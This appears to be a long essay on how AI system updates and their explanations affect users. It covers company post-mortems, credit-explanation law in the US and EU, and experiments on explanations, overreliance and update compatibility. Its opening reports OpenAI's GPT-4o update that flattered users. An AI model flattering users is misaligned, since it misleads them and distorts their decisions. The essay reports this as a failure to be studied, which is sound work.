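After a serious failure, a company sometimes investigates and publishes a detailed post-mortem. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and on May 2 it published its longer account of what had happened. OpenAI explained that several changes had each looked beneficial but together may have weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. It also admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it had released the model anyway because its other tests looked good.

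Users could learn a good deal from OpenAI's explanation about why ChatGPT had changed, though OpenAI described its account of the causes as an early assessment. The explanation came after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, so it could help people reconsider advice they had received but not protect them from it.

Anthropic took longer to explain a more complicated failure. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, 2025, describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse at various times in August and early September. One sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third interfered with how the software picked the next token.

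The server bug began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse, and at its peak, during one hour on August 31, it affected 16%. The post-mortem appeared 43 days after the bug began. Anthropic explained that its tests had not caught the problems users described, that the three bugs produced confusingly different symptoms, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

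This is a careful account, with dates, percentages and technical causes. But someone who got a bad answer from Sonnet 4 in that worst hour still couldn't tell from it whether the bug was responsible, since 84% of requests had gone to the right servers. A label with the model's name would not have helped either, because "Sonnet 4" was correct throughout and the change was in the systems around the model. Users would have needed a record of which type of server had handled each request, and they had no access to one.

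### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Companies choose whether to publish a post-mortem, but the law requires lenders to explain some decisions. In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses credit must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days.

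The reasons must be specific and include the main ones. A lender can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also be factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, "length of residence" is enough, even if the applicant can't tell whether it was too short.

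This is a duty to explain the latest decision, and it can draw attention away from a change. In the earlier example, the applicant's score stayed the same while the bank raised its cut-off. Under Regulation B, a notice that she had missed the qualifying score would be insufficient, so the bank has to list what lowered her score, such as her debt, even if none of it had changed since March. The bank could add that it had raised its cut-off, but the regulation doesn't require that.

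The lender also has some freedom in choosing the main reasons. Under the commentary, it can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. In June our other applicant, with an income of 2 and a history of 2, gets 4 points for income and 2 for history under the new model. Suppose people who just passed average 7 and 3, while all applicants average 4 and 3. She falls furthest short of the people who just passed on income, but falls short of the average for all applicants only on history. If the bank changed its method between two refusals, its stated reason could change even if nothing else did.

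Regulation B comes closer to requiring an explanation of change when someone already has credit, because the lender's decision is then itself a change to the account. A lender generally has to give reasons for closing an account or making its terms worse, for example by cutting one customer's credit limit from 5,000 to 2,000. But the lender can still cite a factor that has stayed the same, if a new model gives that factor more weight. The lender also doesn't have to give reasons under this rule when it worsens the terms for all, or nearly all, accounts of the same class.

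### Reasons for automated decisions in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice considered what this means in case C-203/22, decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

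The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she can see.

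The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which varies the person's data but not the model, so it can't show that the model has changed.

The ruling therefore concerns how the company reached a particular result and doesn't require a comparison with an earlier one. Our loan applicant could ask about both decisions and compare the answers herself, but only if the bank could still explain the March decision and both explanations were detailed enough to show that income counted for less in the later decision.

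Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to ask for an explanation when an organisation uses one of the high-risk systems listed in the Act to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in its decision-making and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Under Article 86 too, the organisation has to explain the decision the person is complaining about but doesn't have to compare it with an earlier one.

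This right's start date is less clear. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for the listed systems. The applicant can safely rely on Article 86 only from December 2027, because it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which are in the postponed chapter. A claimant could argue that it already applies, because Article 86 itself is in a different chapter.

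The AI Act regulates changes to high-risk systems but does not require anyone to explain them to the people affected. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, a system needs a new assessment after any change to its intended purpose or an unplanned change that affects its compliance. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not require a new one. The provider must also keep technical records and monitor the system in use. If the bank's new model were a planned change of this kind, the records could show exactly when the weight on income fell, but the applicant would have no right under Article 86 to see them.

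## Whether explanations help users predict a system

A bank can meet every legal duty to give reasons and still leave an applicant unable to predict what it will do with her next application. Experiments can show whether an explanation helps people in practice. Most of them use a system that stays the same throughout, but they are still relevant to explaining changes, because someone who misunderstands how a system behaves now will usually struggle to see how it differs from an earlier version.

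### Four ways an explanation can help

Studies of explanations measure at least four outcomes and often treat one as evidence of another:

- **Feeling informed:** people rate the explanation or their own understanding, often on a scale from 1 to 7.
- **Predicting the system:** people guess what it will do in cases where they haven't seen its output, and researchers count the correct guesses. This is a test of simulatability.
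- **Relying on it appropriately:** researchers count how often people accept its right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is called overreliance.
- **Deciding better:** researchers compare the accuracy of people's final decisions with and without explanations.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. Someone in a hurry may copy a chatbot's answer without trusting it much.

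Explanations can increase overreliance and still improve users' decisions. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, users accept 75% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 70%. They now accept more wrong answers, but they make 78 correct decisions instead of 70. Accepting every answer would have given them 80. If the system had been right only half the time, the same shift would have lowered their accuracy from 62.5% to 60%.

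Researchers often set a system's accuracy at 50% so that participants see plenty of errors. This is a good way to study overreliance, but it can make explanations look more harmful than they would be with a more accurate system.

### Testing whether people can predict a model

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two kinds of simulatability test. In forward simulation, people study examples of a model's behaviour and then predict its output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output and predict what the model would do if the input changed in a particular way. Our loan applicant needs the second skill to work out how a higher income would affect the decision.

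Such tests are easy to get wrong. A LIME explanation usually reveals the model's output, so people can "predict" that output just by reading it. If the model is usually right, they can also score well by working out the right answer themselves. Hase and Bansal avoided both problems by testing people on inputs shown without explanations and choosing cases in which the model was wrong as often as right. Participants made their predictions once before seeing explanations for other inputs and again afterwards. Hase and Bansal treated the difference between the two rounds as the benefit of the explanations, though some of it might have come from seeing the same material twice.

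Hase and Bansal tested LIME, three other explanation methods and a combination of all four on two models. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two students who had taken a computer science or statistics course gave 2,166 responses.

LIME raised users' accuracy in predicting the income model by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71% (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20 points). Prototype explanations, which show a similar case that the model has learned, raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. No other method clearly helped in either comparison, nor did the combination.

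Even these successes are tentative. Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons by type of data and another ten by type of test, and each set produced one significant result. If no method worked, ten independent comparisons would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. The study was also too small to rule out modest benefits where it found no significant effect.

A reason that was sufficient for a system's old output may give people very little help in predicting when the output will change. In one example, a model rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. One method explained that the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed, the rating became negative. The explanation did not indicate what the rating would be without "bittersweet".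 Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions about this review were right.

### Feeling informed

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that these ratings predicted how accurately participants could predict the system's output. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. The combined explanations were among the best rated but did not clearly help participants predict the system. A company that only asks users whether they like its explanations therefore learns little about whether they understand the system.

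People also overestimate their understanding of ordinary objects. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. People gave themselves lower ratings after trying to write out how a device worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in 2021, with 40 people in a supervised study and 107 crowd workers online. The participants, who were not technical experts, used SHAP explanations of individual decisions to work out how a model behaved in general. They felt they understood the model less well once the researchers examined their understanding. A product could use this effect by asking users to predict the next case before they rate their understanding of the system.

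In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues ran a study in which 30 people used a prototype that recommended meals. People who received an empty explanation reported levels of trust similar to those of people who received a real one. With about ten people in each group, the study could have missed a sizeable difference, but the risk that empty explanations win trust is realistic. Anthropic's refusal message that only restated the filter's category comes close to an empty explanation.

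Technical knowledge may not protect people from this. Ehsan and colleagues concluded that both groups in their robot study trusted the unlabelled numbers more than they should have, and that participants with an AI background were more prone to this.

### When people can read the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of showing people the whole model instead of explaining it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used all eight for some participants and only the number of bathrooms and the floor area for others. Half of each group saw the model's formula.

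Participants first guessed what price the model would predict (g), then saw its prediction (m) and gave their own estimate of the price (p). The difference |m − g| measures their error in simulating the model, and |m − p| how far their own estimate was from its prediction.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates, and people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind those who saw no formula. But being able to predict the simple model didn't make people rely on it more. On ordinary apartments, they departed from its estimates about as much as people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. This made their answers less accurate, because the model's estimates were better than theirs.

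The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's formula corrected a bad prediction less than people who could not, even though the formula showed the cause of the error. The model's price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw a formula also made worse price estimates than people who did not for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

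Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note in a later experiment saying that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those shown a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those shown one in the earlier experiments. Publishing the bank's scoring formula might therefore help applicants predict their scores, but it would not necessarily help the bank's staff catch the formula's errors.

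### When explanations work

Some explanations improve understanding. In 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami studied context-aware systems, which respond to information about a user's situation, such as sensor readings. More than 200 people saw examples of a system's behaviour with various explanations and then took a test. Explaining why the system had acted as it did improved understanding and trust. People understood the system less well when the explanation covered why it had not done something else, though they still performed adequately.

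This casts doubt on the idea that people always benefit most from contrastive explanations. Someone who is told why a system didn't do one particular thing may learn only part of the rule it follows. An explanation can convey the whole rule more easily when the system has only a few inputs, but a chatbot has many.

Explanations can also reduce overreliance if they make an answer easier to check. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they could lose by accepting a wrong one. In their five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI, and overreliance depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. The researchers suggest that some earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because they didn't make checking easy enough.

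Mazes suit this approach because anyone can trace a proposed route to see whether it reaches the exit. A loan applicant can check whether the bank recorded her income correctly, but no explanation of her score lets her check whether she would have repaid the loan.

Another option is to tell people where a system tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people, who detected fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some had help from an AI they believed was 90% accurate, and some had the same help but also saw the AI's accuracy on two kinds of case it handled badly. Ten of the 30 cases were of these kinds.

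The warnings could improve accuracy because people corrected more of the AI's mistakes in cases with warnings and tended to rely on it more in the others. However, the warnings had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. Empty explanations, by contrast, can raise trust without improving anything else.

The benefit depended on whether people would have noticed the AI's failures anyway and whether they could do better themselves. For example, someone who can't tell two bird species apart gains little from learning that the AI can't either. The warnings also described what the AI did without explaining why. The results support the kind of notice that Ferrario and Hatherley propose for the stroke system, provided that the doctor who reads it has another way to assess the patient.

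### When a chatbot argues for its answer

A chatbot's explanation is often an argument that its answer is correct, not an account of how the model produced it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how such arguments affect reliance. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, chosen because fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had known the answers. Participants saw answers from a fictional chatbot, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

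Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced agreement with wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but this finding is based on only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers.

The benefit of sources is consistent with Vasconcelos's argument about the effort of checking. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT calculated how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board, but used the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then found the mistake by checking a source. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they do little to support an answer.

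*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The participants were school graduates who knew the basics but would struggle to solve the problems. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
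|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this better for one-sided arguments, which increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The full reasoning text seems to have helped, since it increased acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones.

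Arguments for and against gave the best protection against wrong answers. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so a gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance, and the idea deserves a larger trial.

### Predicting what a chatbot will do

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a language model's explanation helps people predict its other answers. For example, someone might see a model's answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and then predict its answer if "car" is changed to "sports car". In a test with 50 questions, human participants predicted the answers of GPT-4, now an old model, more accurately when they had its explanations.

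Explanations also raised the accuracy of language models acting as judges, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Explanations written after the answer helped about as much as a chain of thought. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, probably because declining to guess counted as a failure. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the judge guessing more often.

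The benefit also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but that there was much more room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions.

Explanations seem to help less when a model does something unusual. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined models' explanations of their odd behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. The original explanations did not help five language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, predict what would change the behaviour. After researchers trained those models being explained to explain themselves, the new explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

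The difference may arise because an explanation about cheetahs shows what the model has learned about their speed, which also matters for the next question about cheetahs. An explanation of a mistake can include many true statements about the subject and still omit what caused the mistake. The predictors in this experiment were language models, so people might predict better or worse.

Explanations can help on average even if some are very misleading. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's explanations generally helped other models predict its behaviour. However, about 7% of explanations from leading models, and about 15% of those from two small models, led every predictor to the wrong answer.

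Randomness in a system's answers also limits how well users can predict them. If a chatbot answers yes to a question 70% of the time and no the rest, nobody can predict its individual answers with more than 70% accuracy on average, however good the explanation is. A fair test would ask people to estimate how often it answers yes.

### Whether people can recognise a faithful explanation

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can follow how a model uses its own reasoning text. They gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions about solutions to school maths problems. Participants chose which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would change a later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither familiarity with AI nor time spent on a question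 made a significant difference.

In one problem, a man runs several 60-metre sprints, and the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Of the four options, the sentence this depended on was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although a reader would naturally expect it to depend on an earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres.

This shows that people are bad at predicting what a change to the text would do. Their accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3-32B. As with other deletion tests, the result doesn't prove that the model ignored the sentence about 60 metres, because the problem also gives the distance.

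People may do better at noticing deliberately false reasons. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that users trusted a model's explanations less when researchers had told it to misrepresent its reasoning. However, Palod and colleagues cite the same study as finding that people trusted faithful and unfaithful explanations equally when they saw each on its own, which is how chatbot users normally see them.

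Participants in Palod's study also seem to have judged explanations by how they read. They found 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they did not record how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers.

Developers can make a text look more like a record than it is. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that showing people an AI's reasoning made them trust it more but use less of what only they knew. For the longer version of this reasoning, the researchers had a model rewrite the original text as three first-person reasons for the decision, as if it were working out the answer at that moment. This made the text quick to read, but the trust it produced is not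 evidence that people recognised faithful reasoning.

### What people want to know after a surprise

People often ask for an explanation because they expected something else. In 2021, Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill showed 181 people the output of a system that sorted texts into categories, along with explanations of either why it chose a category or why it chose that category instead of another. Explaining only why the system made its choice was suitable when the output matched people's expectations. Neither kind of explanation seemed suitable when it didn't, though the explanations that compared two categories contained some of what people needed.

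Knowing what a user expected is not enough to write a good explanation. A surprised user may suspect a mistake and want to know whether the output is right. Explaining why the system chose "sport" over "politics" doesn't answer that question, because a wrong choice can also have a clear reason.

Taschdjian (2020), in *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?*, asked 120 people about a robot that had folded a shirt inside out. One explanation was that the person's other shirts had a label inside the collar and this one didn't. Taschdjian reports a clear preference for contrastive explanations in words, but each participant saw only one type of explanation and chose between words, pictures and a chart. The experiment therefore shows that people preferred words to pictures or a chart, but it does not show that they preferred a contrast to a plain cause.

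Someone who sees a text put in the wrong category can compare the output with her own reading. Our loan applicant, by contrast, expected an approval because the bank had approved her in March. If she learns only why her June score was too low, she still doesn't know whether she had always misunderstood the bank's rules or whether they have changed.

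## How users react when a system is updated

A few researchers have replaced a system partway through a study to see how people respond when what they have learned about its mistakes no longer applies.

### How a better system can lead to worse decisions

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied people who see an AI system's recommendation and then decide whether to follow it. After enough cases, these people form a mental model of the system, which at its simplest is a rule for which cases they trust it on.

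In their example, a doctor uses a system that predicts whether patients will need to return to hospital after discharge. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

Suppose she sees 100 patients, 20 of them elderly. The old version is wrong about five, all of them younger. She accepts its advice on the elderly patients, checks the 80 younger ones herself and catches all five mistakes, so all 100 of her decisions are right. The new version corrects those five mistakes but makes two new ones on elderly patients. If she keeps accepting its advice on elderly patients, she misses both, and her correct decisions fall from 100 to 98 even though the system's correct answers have risen from 95 to 98.

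A doctor who accepted every recommendation would have made 98 right decisions instead of 95. The update therefore helps this doctor but harms one who had learned the old version's weaknesses.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure how much an update disrupts with a compatibility score. Among the cases the old version got right, it is the share that the new version also gets right:

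C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

Here h₁ is the old version, h₂ is the new one, and A is 1 if a version's recommendation for case x is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the doctor's example, the old version was right about 95 patients and the new version is right about 93 of those. The score is therefore 93/95, or about 0.98, and the five mistakes that the new version corrected don't affect it.

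An update that changes nothing scores a perfect 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. The score also treats all new errors alike. If both new errors had been on younger patients, it would still be 93/95, but the doctor would have caught them. Bansal and colleagues propose a stricter standard, a "locally compatible" update, which stays right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it. Developers of a widely used product can rarely track what each user trusts, so the overall score is the practical substitute.

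To see how compatible ordinary updates are, the researchers trained models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, then trained replacements on 5,000. Every replacement was better at separating the two outcomes, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. One type of credit model scored 0.66, meaning that the replacement got about a third of the original's correct predictions wrong. Routine retraining seldom uses 25 times as much data, so a typical update would probably disrupt less than this.

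### An update in the middle of a game

Bansal and colleagues then tested the effect on people. Online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so workers couldn't learn the task itself. They could learn only which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as those that were both blue and square. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the answer computed for them, but they earned nothing for doing so.

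Each worker judged 150 objects. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, Marvin kept getting the same kind of object wrong. For a second group, the update was compatible, so Marvin might then be wrong only about small blue squares. For a third group, Marvin began making mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly.

The compatible update improved workers' results. With the incompatible one, they did worse than if Marvin had stayed at 80%. Their results dropped after that update, then levelled off as they learned the new pattern. Hatherley points out that such a recovery period could be dangerous in medicine, even if performance eventually returns to its earlier level.

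The size of the effect depends heavily on the payments. A worker who always knew when to trust Marvin would earn $2.40 over 75 objects at 80% accuracy and $2.55 at 85%. A single wrong acceptance costs 16 cents, more than the 15 cents gained from the higher accuracy. The experiment used a heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions. With smaller penalties or a larger improvement in accuracy, people could benefit from an update even while relearning when to trust the system.

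### When the reasons change but the predictions don't

An update can also change a system's explanations. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, isolated this effect by keeping the predictions the same. Participants judged whether 15 mushrooms were poisonous with help from an AI, which gave its own prediction for each one and highlighted the two features that SHAP ranked as most important. They then heard that the developers were updating the model, and judged 15 more.

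In the second phase, participants saw explanations from one of three updated models. All three made the same predictions as the old model on these mushrooms. On average, the explanations shared 100%, 60% or 10% of their highlighted features with those the old model would have given. The study had 361 valid participants, none of whom learned whether their own answers or the AI's were right.

People noticed the changed explanations only slightly. Asked how different the updated model's features were, the medium- and low-similarity groups scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the group whose explanations stayed the same, though the 95% confidence interval for the low-similarity group just included zero. There was no reliable change in people's trust in the AI or in how often they agreed with it.

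Few people know which features make a mushroom poisonous, so Wang and Yin ran two more experiments about loan repayment. A pilot study had shown that people consider income, credit score and loan amount relevant, but not the borrower's state or the month of the loan. In one experiment, with 394 valid participants, the old model's explanations cited irrelevant features and those of the less similar updates cited relevant ones. In the other, with 412, this was reversed.

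The table shows the change in trust and satisfaction in the low-similarity group minus the change in the group with unchanged explanations. Values are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Irrelevant features became relevant | Relevant features became irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated trust, everyone** | +0.27 (0.00 to 0.53) | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) |
| **Stated trust, those who understood the old model best** | +0.52 (0.07 to 0.97) | −0.52 (−0.90 to −0.10) |
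| **Satisfaction, everyone** | +0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) |

Participants therefore felt better about the model when its reasons moved closer to what they already believed, and worse when its reasons moved away. But their agreement with its predictions did not reliably change in either experiment. A company that surveyed users' trust after an update could easily conclude, wrongly, that users who reported a change in trust were also acting differently.

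These updates would also have had a perfect compatibility score on the cases people saw, because the predictions were identical. An update can therefore unsettle users even when it introduces no new errors.

### Does a bigger change look like a better model?

In the mushroom experiment, 98 participants correctly answered all three questions about how the old model worked. Wang and Yin studied their responses with a path analysis, which estimates a chain of relationships between measurements. The more these participants thought the explanations had changed, the more they believed the model's accuracy had risen. Those who believed this also tended to trust the model more. The same link between perceived change and perceived accuracy appeared in both loan experiments.

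Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to be improvements and use the size of the change to judge how much the system has improved. This is plausible, but participants reported how much they thought the system had changed and improved in the same questionnaire at the end. Someone who was generally impressed by the update might have given high answers to both questions. Wang and Yin could randomly assign the explanations people saw, but not their beliefs about accuracy.

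If Wang and Yin are right, a detailed account of a large change could make users overconfident. In their study, they made one of the updated models by retraining it mostly on smooth-capped mushrooms. Its explanations then rarely highlighted the cap's surface, because that feature hardly varied in the new data. A true explanation of the change would have mentioned the skewed data, which is a reason for caution, but participants saw only that the highlighted features had changed.

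An update notice should therefore state measured accuracy, including for any group of cases where it fell, so that users don't have to infer accuracy from the size of the change. Wang and Yin recommend highlighting the parts of an explanation that have changed and saying why. This could help when a model has found a real pattern that people don't expect. But their results suggest that a false reason could also increase users' trust if it matched what they already believed. If our bank announced that it now gave more weight to credit history, many applicants would probably find this sensible whether or not it was true.

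### When nobody announces the update

Wang and Yin told every participant about the update. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice an update without being told. They asked 252 people to identify portraits from the American Civil War with a facial recognition system. For each of a person's eight searches, the software randomly used either a 2017 model or a 2021 model. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous one.

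Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it had not. One reason may be that the portrait usually differed from one search to the next, so a participant who saw new kinds of faces in the results couldn't easily tell whether the model or the portrait was responsible. One person thought that a model had begun to consider ethnic features, although it had not changed.

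The number of results was a strong clue to whether the model had changed. The old model returned 378 on average and the new one 20, and the screen showed the number for both searches. But neither differences in the number of results nor waiting time, which the researchers varied deliberately, significantly affected people's judgements. Their judgements were related to how accurate each model had seemed. The direction of this relationship is unclear, because Mohanty and colleagues say in one place that it made people more likely to detect a change and in another that it made them less likely.

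Participants rated the new model as more accurate than the old one, at 33.6 versus 18.3 on a scale from −100 to 100. People can apparently prefer a better model's results without being able to say when it replaced the old one.

People using the new model also scrolled through about 12 fewer results and finished about 17 seconds sooner. Merely believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to what they did, except that they scrolled through two more results.

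Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people gained little from the better model, but a rough estimate suggests that an unannounced update can help people considerably. Participants found 62.6% of the true matches in the new model's results, compared with 56.1% for the old model, and were no more accurate when they declared a match. These percentages leave out true matches that the model never showed them. In separate tests, the old model retrieved 54% of true matches and the new one 76%. Multiplying the two stages suggests that people would find about 30% of all true matches with the old model and about 48% with the new one. The estimate is rough because the percentages come from different tests.

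These results may not apply to chatbots, where a change in tone can be more obvious than a change in search results. Mohanty and colleagues mention complaints from users of Replika, a companion chatbot, after updates changed how it talked. But complaints can't show how often people wrongly suspect a change, because people who notice nothing unusual have no reason to complain. The 62% false-alarm rate is a reason to check the records before concluding that a chatbot has changed, though the experiment may have raised that rate by asking about a change after every search.

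### Do announcements and descriptions help?

In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues followed ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War portraits. The site had added the new model and let people switch between it and the old one. The users knew which was which, but the site gave them no details about how the models differed. Over two weeks, they preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19.

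The users came up with their own theories about how the models differed. One thought the new model read words written on the photos. Others believed the old one paid more attention to hats. Some found the old model slower, possibly because it gave them hundreds more faces to look through, although both models took the same time to retrieve results. Telling people only that there is a "new model" can therefore lead them to look for differences without helping them find the right ones. But the study had ten users and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the announcement improved their decisions.

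A description of where the new version fails could be more useful. Cabrera and colleagues found that warning people about an AI's weak spots helped them correct its mistakes. They suggest rerunning the analysis behind those warnings after each update and telling users what has changed. They recommend keeping the descriptions short, covering only common or serious failures, and telling people what to do about those failures. But they tested the warnings on a system that was not updated.

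A good description for the doctor would be: "The new version is wrong about one in ten elderly patients. We found no errors on younger patients." If this held for her 100 patients, she could get every decision right again by checking only the 20 elderly ones, instead of the 80 she had to check before the update. She benefits fully from the better model only if she learns both where it has become worse and where it has improved.

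### Limiting the change instead

Developers can also try to make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues do this by changing how a model learns. Training normally minimises a loss L, a measure of the model's errors. They add a second penalty:

L_c = L + λ · D

D is the new model's loss on the cases that the old model got right, and λ sets how much weight D gets. When λ is 1, an error on one of those cases adds twice as much to the total loss as the same error elsewhere.

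Increasing λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of performance, but increasing it further made the new models noticeably worse. Training the new model to imitate the old one's predictions worked less well, partly because the new model could copy the old one's mistakes.

In the doctor's case, suppose the developer has two possible updates. Update A is the one described above. Update B corrects only one of the old version's five errors but makes no new ones.

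| | Right answers from the system | Compatibility score | Right decisions if the doctor keeps her old habits | Right decisions if she accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version** | 95 | – | 100 | 95 |
| **Update A** | 98 | 93/95 | 98 | 98 |
| **Update B** | 96 | 95/95 | 100 | 96 |

If the doctor keeps her old habits, update B is better for her patients, but four old errors remain, so she has to keep checking 80 patients. Update A is better for a new doctor who has no old habits and accepts everything. Developers who always chose compatibility could keep a product's old weaknesses for years because existing users had learned to work around them.

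One possible answer is to give different users different updates. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) reports that this can improve the balance between compatibility and accuracy, but in one comparison the same method improved the balance by 72% for one simulated user and worsened it by 21% for another. Personalized updates would also be harder to explain, since two doctors in the same hospital could get different advice about the same patient.

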